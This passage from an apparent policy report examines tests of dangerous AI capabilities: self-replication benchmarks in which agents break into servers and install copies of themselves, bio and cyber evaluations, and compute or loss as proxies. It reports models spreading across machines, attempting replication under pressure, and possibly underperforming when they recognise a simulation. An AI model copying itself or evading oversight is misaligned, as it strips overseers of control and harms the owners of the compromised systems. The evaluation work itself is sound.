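Here g is 1 for a success and at most 0.5 for a failure. D rewards longer chains of copies, V speed, S stealth, and I the quality of reasoning and tool use. P penalises heavy use of computing resources, and using up the whole budget for any one resource halves the model's score. The model's overall score is the geometric mean of its five task scores, so one or two scores near zero pull it down even if the rest are high.

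The R-score rankings are odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76, level with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed five. Raizada and colleagues explain that the R-score measures efficiency, but that does not fully account for the numbers. With chains limited to one copy, as in these tasks, D cannot exceed 0.78, and by the published formula a model that failed three of the five tasks could score at most about 51, which is less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported score. The pass counts are safer to rely on, and efficiency matters little to a regulator here anyway, because a model that replicates slowly and wastes memory can still replicate.

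Pan and colleagues reported that an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when they gave it access to the target computer. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, first demonstrated the whole process, including the break-in, in 2026. Their agents had to get into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a language model there and get it answering requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Models that run only on their developers' servers could not copy themselves, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The table gives the success rates among runs in which the model did not refuse.

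| Model | Released | Runs refused | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
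| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

If Air and colleagues had counted refusals as failures, GPT-5.4 would have scored 15%.

These runs also show that a model's average score on the stages of a task can far exceed the rate at which it completes the whole task. Claude Opus 4 gained access in all 36 runs, found the files to copy in 35, transferred them in 8, started the copied model in 4 and got a response from it in 2. Its success rates at each stage, counting only the runs that reached it, were 100%, 97%, 23%, 50% and 50%. A benchmark that averaged these rates would report 64%, although the model completed the whole task in only 6% of runs. AISI's "over 60%" comes from different tasks, but it could also overstate how often a model would complete the whole process.

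Low scores on the whole task also rose quickly. GPT-5.1 failed 85 times in a row, which puts its true success rate on this test below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. By the standards of these evaluations, that is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which succeeded in a third of its attempts.

Even a low success rate may be enough for a replicator to spread. The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. At Opus 4's success rate, a copy would need about 18 attempts to make another, compared with fewer than two at Opus 4.6's rate. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Eighteen attempts fit well within ten days, provided there are enough targets as weak as the ones in the test.

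That proviso is the main limit on the result. Each target had a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the defences that real companies run, and it stored login details where real applications seldom keep them. The instructions told the agent which machine to attack. Each target also needed a powerful graphics processor, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. They did show that copies can make further copies. Given one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines on three continents in under three hours. In the more controlled runs with Qwen3.5-122B, however, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% and then 6% at later steps, against different targets.

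Anthropic then asked whether AI models need powerful processors to replicate. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. One small model got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, a pattern Air and colleagues also found. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in tests that the researchers had simplified by removing some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

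Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the tests do not show self-replication, because they were simplified and the model in control ran on a different computer. The objection is fair about the word "self", but a model that installs working copies remotely has still shown most of the skills that RepliBench found missing in 2025. The remaining step is for a model small enough to fit on the device to do the same. The forecast of when that will happen is a guess based on a trend that may not continue.

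None of these scores shows that a model would replicate unprompted. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts. However, Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which agents have to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shrinks it. These findings are compatible, because a model might copy itself only when extra copies help with its task.

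### What makes the suite cheap, and what that costs in realism

RepliBench is cheap to repeat because software runs and scores the tasks, outside services are simulated, and the same tasks can be reused for every new model. Ten attempts at each of the 86 tasks make 860 runs, which would cost roughly $8,600 if each run cost about the same as the $10 average in AISI's hacking tests. Adding a model to the comparison requires little more than computing and someone to read the transcripts.

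Computing costs are no lower for component tests than for tests of whole replication, though. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour. If each run took an hour, all 59 attempts by Qwen3.6-27B would have cost about $60 to $120. Their test is cheap because it leaves out what is expensive to reproduce, above all money, identity checks and defended networks. RepliBench covers more of these, but only in simulation.

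Simulated tests can overstate or understate what a model could do in the real world. They can overstate it because a simulated cloud provider may not freeze a suspicious account and a sandbox has no security team watching it. This error is tolerable in a test meant to rule out a capability, because a model that fails the easier version would probably fail the real one. Understating the capability is worse, because a regulator might be reassured by a low score from a model that recognized the simulation and declined to attempt the task.

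More realistic tests would help with the second problem, but they are hard to run safely. A replication test on the live internet could go wrong the way AISI's hacking test did in July 2026, and could leave behind copies that the evaluators would have to track down. AISI lists whole-task tests in realistic security environments as future work, but considers the complexity of real systems a serious obstacle.

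### What a saturated test can still tell a regulator

AISI's published scores end in the third quarter of 2025, when the components were not yet saturated. The best models averaged a little over 60% and scored much higher on the early stages than on the later ones. Newer models have probably closed much of the gap, given the 2026 findings of Air and colleagues and of Zhou and Freeman, though neither team ran RepliBench.

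The break-in stage of Air and colleagues' test is already saturated. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 broke in on every run, and Opus 4.6 did on 35 of 36. An official who saw only these scores would miss the increase in the models' overall success, which ranges from 6% to 81%.

If a model passes the test for every component, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the necessary skills. But even a perfect score need not mean that the model could replicate successfully or would try to, as AISI says of its own benchmark. The regulator then turns to other evidence, such as how well the developer protects the weights, who monitors the model's actions, and how the model does on a harder test of the whole sequence.

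The old suite is still useful for testing weaker models. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, which is worth knowing about a model that anyone can download, although its true success rate could still be as high as 11%. Its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B, succeeded in 13% of its runs. Such tests therefore have to be repeated with each release, and a cheap suite is well suited to that.

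Component scores also show where defenders could intervene. If models can rent computers but cannot pass identity checks, stricter checks at cloud providers would delay replication for a while. If they can break in but struggle to move large files, unusual transfers are worth watching for. Anthropic's advice after its October tests was to make devices harder to infect, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

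A high score on an autonomous replication test now has fewer consequences than it once would have. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category whose results no longer delay a release. A regulator that wants results on this test to have consequences would have to set its own threshold.

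## Which low-cost tests exist for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities?

Evaluators have far more ready-made tests for weapons and hacking than for replication. The biology and chemistry tests are mostly sets of exam questions, while the hacking tests are challenges on deliberately vulnerable systems. Software can mark nearly all of them, and frontier models now do well on most. How much that should worry a regulator depends on whether a high-scoring model can help a person carry out real tasks, which several research groups have tested with volunteers since 2025.

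### Question sets in biology and chemistry

LAB-Bench, published in 2024 by the research organisation FutureHouse, consists of multiple-choice questions about a biologist's daily work. According to *K-Bench* (2026), it covers reasoning about the literature, understanding laboratory protocols (the written recipes for experiments), working with DNA sequences and interpreting figures. The protocol questions are still fairly hard for models. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on them, against 54% for human experts. A successor, LABBench2, adds free-response questions, according to *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026).

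BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) tests whether a model can find the mistake that would make an experiment fail in a protocol that also contains harmless changes. Another model marks the answers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on this test for four open-weight models, from 12.5% for Qwen3-Coder to 25% for gpt-oss-120b.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its collaborators developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about practical laboratory problems, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. If any combination of statements can be correct, a random guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. This all-or-nothing scoring is also why experts' scores look so low.

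The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the most recent public scores. It compares the company's open-weight model Beam with 12 other open models and includes three more SecureBio sets, on human pathogens, molecular biology and advanced biology problems.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best of 13 models | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% | 52% |
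| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| WMDP, chemistry questions | 408 | none given | 78.2% | 62.4% |

The VCT has only 107 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The order of the leading models therefore means little, but their lead over the experts is much larger than the margin of error. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. In several of these tests, they answered only questions in their own field.

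The last row comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which also has biology and cyber questions. Specialists wrote its four-option questions about knowledge closely related to weapons work and left out anything too sensitive to publish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam's 62.4% as "limited" capability. That description is hard to assess because there is no expert score for comparison, only the 25% that guessing would produce. The scoring method probably also understates what the models know. The evaluators recorded which of the four letters the model considered most likely to come next, so a model that normally reasons before answering could not do so. A low WMDP score obtained this way is therefore weak grounds for ruling out a dangerous capability.

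Questions like these do not show whether a model can carry out a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another SecureBio test, gives an agent biology software and a job to finish, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one task, the agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence, and a program checks the design. Eleven of Reflection's 13 models solved all ten versions of this task at least once in three tries, including Beam, which succeeded in only 82% of its individual attempts. In a harder task, on the screening that DNA suppliers do, the best model averaged 46.2%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced BioBasicsBench, which is closer to ordinary bench work. Its 100 tasks require agents to interpret raw experimental data, including the kind of ambiguous images that papers tend to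 leave out.

### Whether high scores meant real help

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

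Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the workflow, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The organisers had picked these models partly for their high scores on VCT and on LAB-Bench's protocol questions. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

The headline result is noisy because so few people finished. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With the numbers they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model group did better on the finer measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six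 days sooner. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models don't have a very large effect on novices like these, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

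Even so, the result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's estimates. A test that narrows expert disagreement is very useful to regulators, and the question sets had not done this.

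Other laboratory trials have been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one that Anthropic ran with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with five people in each group, in which the AI users tended to do better. The pilot took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never worked in a wet lab, and its comparison group had only the internet. Both trials were too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

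Models help novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, the same three groups scored 41.3%, 10.4% and 31%. The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The results on the question sets come from only ten people, who each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without AI.

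In the same study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% alone, while the novices using them scored 42.2%. (The novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.) A model's score can therefore overstate what a novice gets from it, even on tasks done at a computer. The models also gave no advantage on a long virology task for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already provided the help that models are best at giving.

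A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for lab work. The reason is still disputed. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the feel for cells and equipment that people acquire by practice. Consistent with this explanation, both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

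The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and chat records for one task, molecular cloning. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer. Sixty people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

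The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so the 41% probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that poor manual skill explains nearly all the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded prompts better. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio also took part in the reanalysis and builds many of the tests in question, but the counts from the notebooks do not depend on its wider argument.

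What a high score on a low-cost test means depends on what holds novices back. If manual skill is the main barrier, scores will keep rising while the danger from novices rises slowly, and a high score will often be a false alarm. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the reassuring result of 2025 is already out of date. Low scores are useful under either explanation. A model that can't answer a troubleshooting question will presumably mislead a novice who asks it the same thing, so a score well below the experts' still supports ruling out that kind of help. However, few new models score that low.

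Uplift trials cost less relative to question sets than their reputation suggests. METR (2026) puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and VCT at an estimated $0.4 million. Question sets can be reused, but that matters less when models beat the experts within months. Time limits uplift trials more than money does. Four people worked full-time on the Active Site trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the cheap tests mean, and relying on the cheap tests in between. As METR acknowledges, this works only for releases a developer can reverse. An open-weight model can't be recalled if a trial six months later turns out badly.

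Some developers have tried quicker trials in which participants only write a plan. In Anthropic's 2025 version, Claude Opus 4 raised plan scores 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 1.70-fold, and the result contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Opus 4. Reflection gave 20 people without science backgrounds five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The mean score was 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Although the scores were low, the trial had no group working without a model, so it could compare the two models but not measure uplift.

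### Hacking challenges and simulated networks

Cybench consists of self-contained capture-the-flag challenges, and AISI has a similar private set. Software runs and marks the tasks in both. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks from the private set and sorts them by the experience a human would need: 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience in the field.

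By the spring of 2026, models were passing many of the tasks in the hardest tier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have released stronger models since then.

Such a puzzle leaves out most of an attack. In a cyber range, evaluators build a small simulated company network, and the agent has to move through it from machine to machine. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes both puzzles and ranges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on its ranges half the time. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

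These tests went unsolved only slightly longer than the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, two months later, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had yet solved Cooling Tower. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A regulator who had ruled out the capability based on the earlier failure would have had to reverse that conclusion, even though no new product had been released.

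AISI has also raised its estimate of the overall pace. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

Cyber tests can measure dangerous capability more directly than biology questions because an agent in a cyber range does the work itself. Its success doesn't depend on a novice's understanding or practical skill, so its score is more closely tied to the harm it could cause. For the same reason, uplift studies may be less informative about cyber risk. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for AISI with 157 people, half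 of whom had AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Half of the AI users also ran into refusals. The trial measured how much chatting with a model helped people, which is a different danger from an agent working on its own. Within about three months of the end of data collection in January 2026, a model was finishing a 32-step attack with no human operator.

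The ranges are still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside, and have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), agents attacking fixed ranges succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario, and adding AI defenders reduced that to between 0% and 55%. Defenders that improve along with the attackers might also keep a range from saturating. But the score then depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, so a model could look safer to a regulator because the evaluators had upgraded the defenders.

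### How the formats compare

| Format | Automation | Need for experts | Sensitivity of the material | What a score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Complete | To write and check questions | Fairly low, because writers leave out the worst | A low score supports a rule-out if the model could reason first. A high one says little about practical help |
| Open answers on protocols | A second model marks | To write rubrics and check the marking | Moderate | Much the same, with less room for guessing |
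| Biology agent tasks | Nearly complete | To design tasks and checks | High for some tasks | A low score suggests the model can't do that step. A high one shows it can, on a computer |
| Single hacking challenges | Complete | To write challenges | Low for old competition puzzles, very high for unpublished flaws | A low score with a generous budget supports a rule-out. A high one calls for a range |
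| Simulated networks | Complete once built | To build the network | High | A low score is informative for a short time. A high one shows the model can attack weakly defended networks |
| Uplift studies | Very little | Throughout | High if realistic | Either result counts, if the study is large enough |

The automated formats differ little in price. One run of The Last Ones with the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs at the highest of these prices would cost about $850, so a regulator can afford to use a suitable existing range rather than settle for puzzles.

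### Once most models pass

One view is that these tests are no longer informative. METR points out that in biology, developers used to rule out risk by showing that a model did worse than experts, but models now do better. The question sets therefore can't clearly rule out risk, and given the laboratory results, they can't clearly confirm it either. A regulator who receives another score of 55% on VCT learns only that the model is one of many with similar scores, and has to look at safeguards or harder tests to learn more.

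Developers still use such scores to compare models with one another. Beam came first of 13 on the human pathogen test, but Reflection rated its biological risk as "Limited" on the grounds that comparable open models were already available. The comparison is accurate and useful, but each release justified this way becomes part of the baseline for the next, so models across the field could come to score well above the experts without any developer reporting a material increase in risk.

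The other view is that such tests can still screen everyone else, as the replication tests do. AISI's results support this for hacking. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5 had. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been at the cyber frontier. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. For a few hundred dollars or less per model, such results can help a regulator decide which of a dozen smaller developers to examine closely.

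The biology tests vary in difficulty. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on the human pathogen test, with the lowest at 48.3% against the experts' 31%. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, found only a quarter of the mistakes in BioLP-bench. The pathogen test therefore no longer screens out even the weaker models in that group, but they can still do badly on BioLP-bench. A regulator should check whether the weakest model that would cause concern can already pass a test, because the top model's score does not show this.

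The screen is also likely to stay useful only briefly for hacking. AISI found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag held, open-weight models able to finish The Last Ones would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming it would hold, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open developers might take longer to match.

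## Can compute, training loss or general benchmarks replace dangerous-capability tests?

Frontier models now pass most of the published tests on weapons and hacking, and specialists have to write every replacement. A regulator could avoid much of that work by measuring a model's general capability and assuming that its dangerous capabilities rise with it. The easiest general measure to obtain is training compute, which the developer already knows before anyone tests the model.

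### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Some laws use it to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate the count from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

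operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An inspector could check that figure against the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 29 days to reach the threshold.

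Reporting training compute costs almost nothing, and the figures are roughly comparable across companies. Developers also know the approximate total before training begins, so a regulator could learn about a large model months before anyone can test it.

But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes, 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 model with about 1/44 of the compute. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models. Still, if efficiency keeps improving, models just under a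 fixed threshold will be more capable each year.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, often far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, like California's, could therefore miss some of the world's most capable models, depending on how it counts later rounds of training.

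The count also leaves out the compute used to run the model after training, although AISI found that success at hacking keeps rising as that compute increases. So a regulator can use the count to see which companies are training large models, but can learn little from it about what those models can do.

### Training loss

Training loss is a closer measure of ability than compute because it reflects how well the model learned. Before a language model becomes a chatbot or an agent, it is pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Evaluators can then show it text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token.

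Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.25, then gives "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69. Their average, about 0.77, is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, as if the model had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. Lower values of both measures mean that the model predicts the text better.

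Measuring this is cheap. The model only has to read a fixed text once, with no agent to supervise and no answers to mark.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using perplexity to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), also included OpenAI's own record. The first two columns below come from the figures that overfeed.news listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability (geometric mean) the model gave the correct token.

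| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small movements on this scale correspond to very large changes in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which point. Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear next. That uncertainty is part of the argument for a general measure, which could give warning of a jump in ability even if nobody has thought of the right specific test.

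Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Under this proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

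METR then analysed the published data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

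The acceleration may be temporary. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Solving that problem could have released two years of accumulated research at once, and the pace may then drop again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test text is small. The cause matters a great deal for forecasts, but less for a regulator deciding whether to order more tests of the newest model, because either explanation gives reason to look.

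### What the loss figure misses

Loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and this can greatly increase its ability without changing the pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but listed drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

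OpenAI's models are the clearest example of how models with similar loss can differ in capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Kaplan's post gave them scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that combines many tests. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137. A limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. Don't Worry About the Vase similarly notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they are almost three years apart.

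Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much of models' progress does not show up in loss. Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined measure, from the perplexity of the underlying base model and the release date. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At any given perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall, so about half of the progress did not show up in loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result did not depend much on whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve only reflects more training on code.

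Training loss can also change pace when broad measures of ability do not. OpenAI's loss fell unusually fast in 2026, while two combined measures of ability, the Epoch index and METR's MCI, stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. An official watching only the loss that year would have seen cause for alarm that did not appear in either index.

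### One number from a company's private text

OpenAI measures its models on its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A regulator could reasonably conclude from a series of these measurements that OpenAI's newest base model predicts code better than the last one, and that the improvement was faster or slower than usual. Both conclusions assume that OpenAI kept the test code unchanged and out of the training data, which someone with inside access would have to check.

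The regulator could not use the loss figure to rank companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The units differ partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative log probabilities sum to 1,050 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,200 tokens, its model's loss is 1,050 / 1,200, or 0.875. If the other splits it into 1,500, its model's loss is 0.70, and that model appears to have reached the range where OpenAI expects transformative abilities.

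Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead of tokens easily fixes this. Ivanov adjusted for the difference, and Taylor and McCoy propose their own method in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. A third party could also build a shared test text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider fairly easy.

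Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues show that a company could worsen its model's score without weakening the model. In their example, a model never produces the letter Z, so it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because perplexity is calculated from the logarithm of these probabilities, it becomes infinite, however capable the model is. Anyone would spot a missing letter, but subtler tricks might go unnoticed. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss suddenly improves. These checks would make the measure more expensive to use. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could amend.

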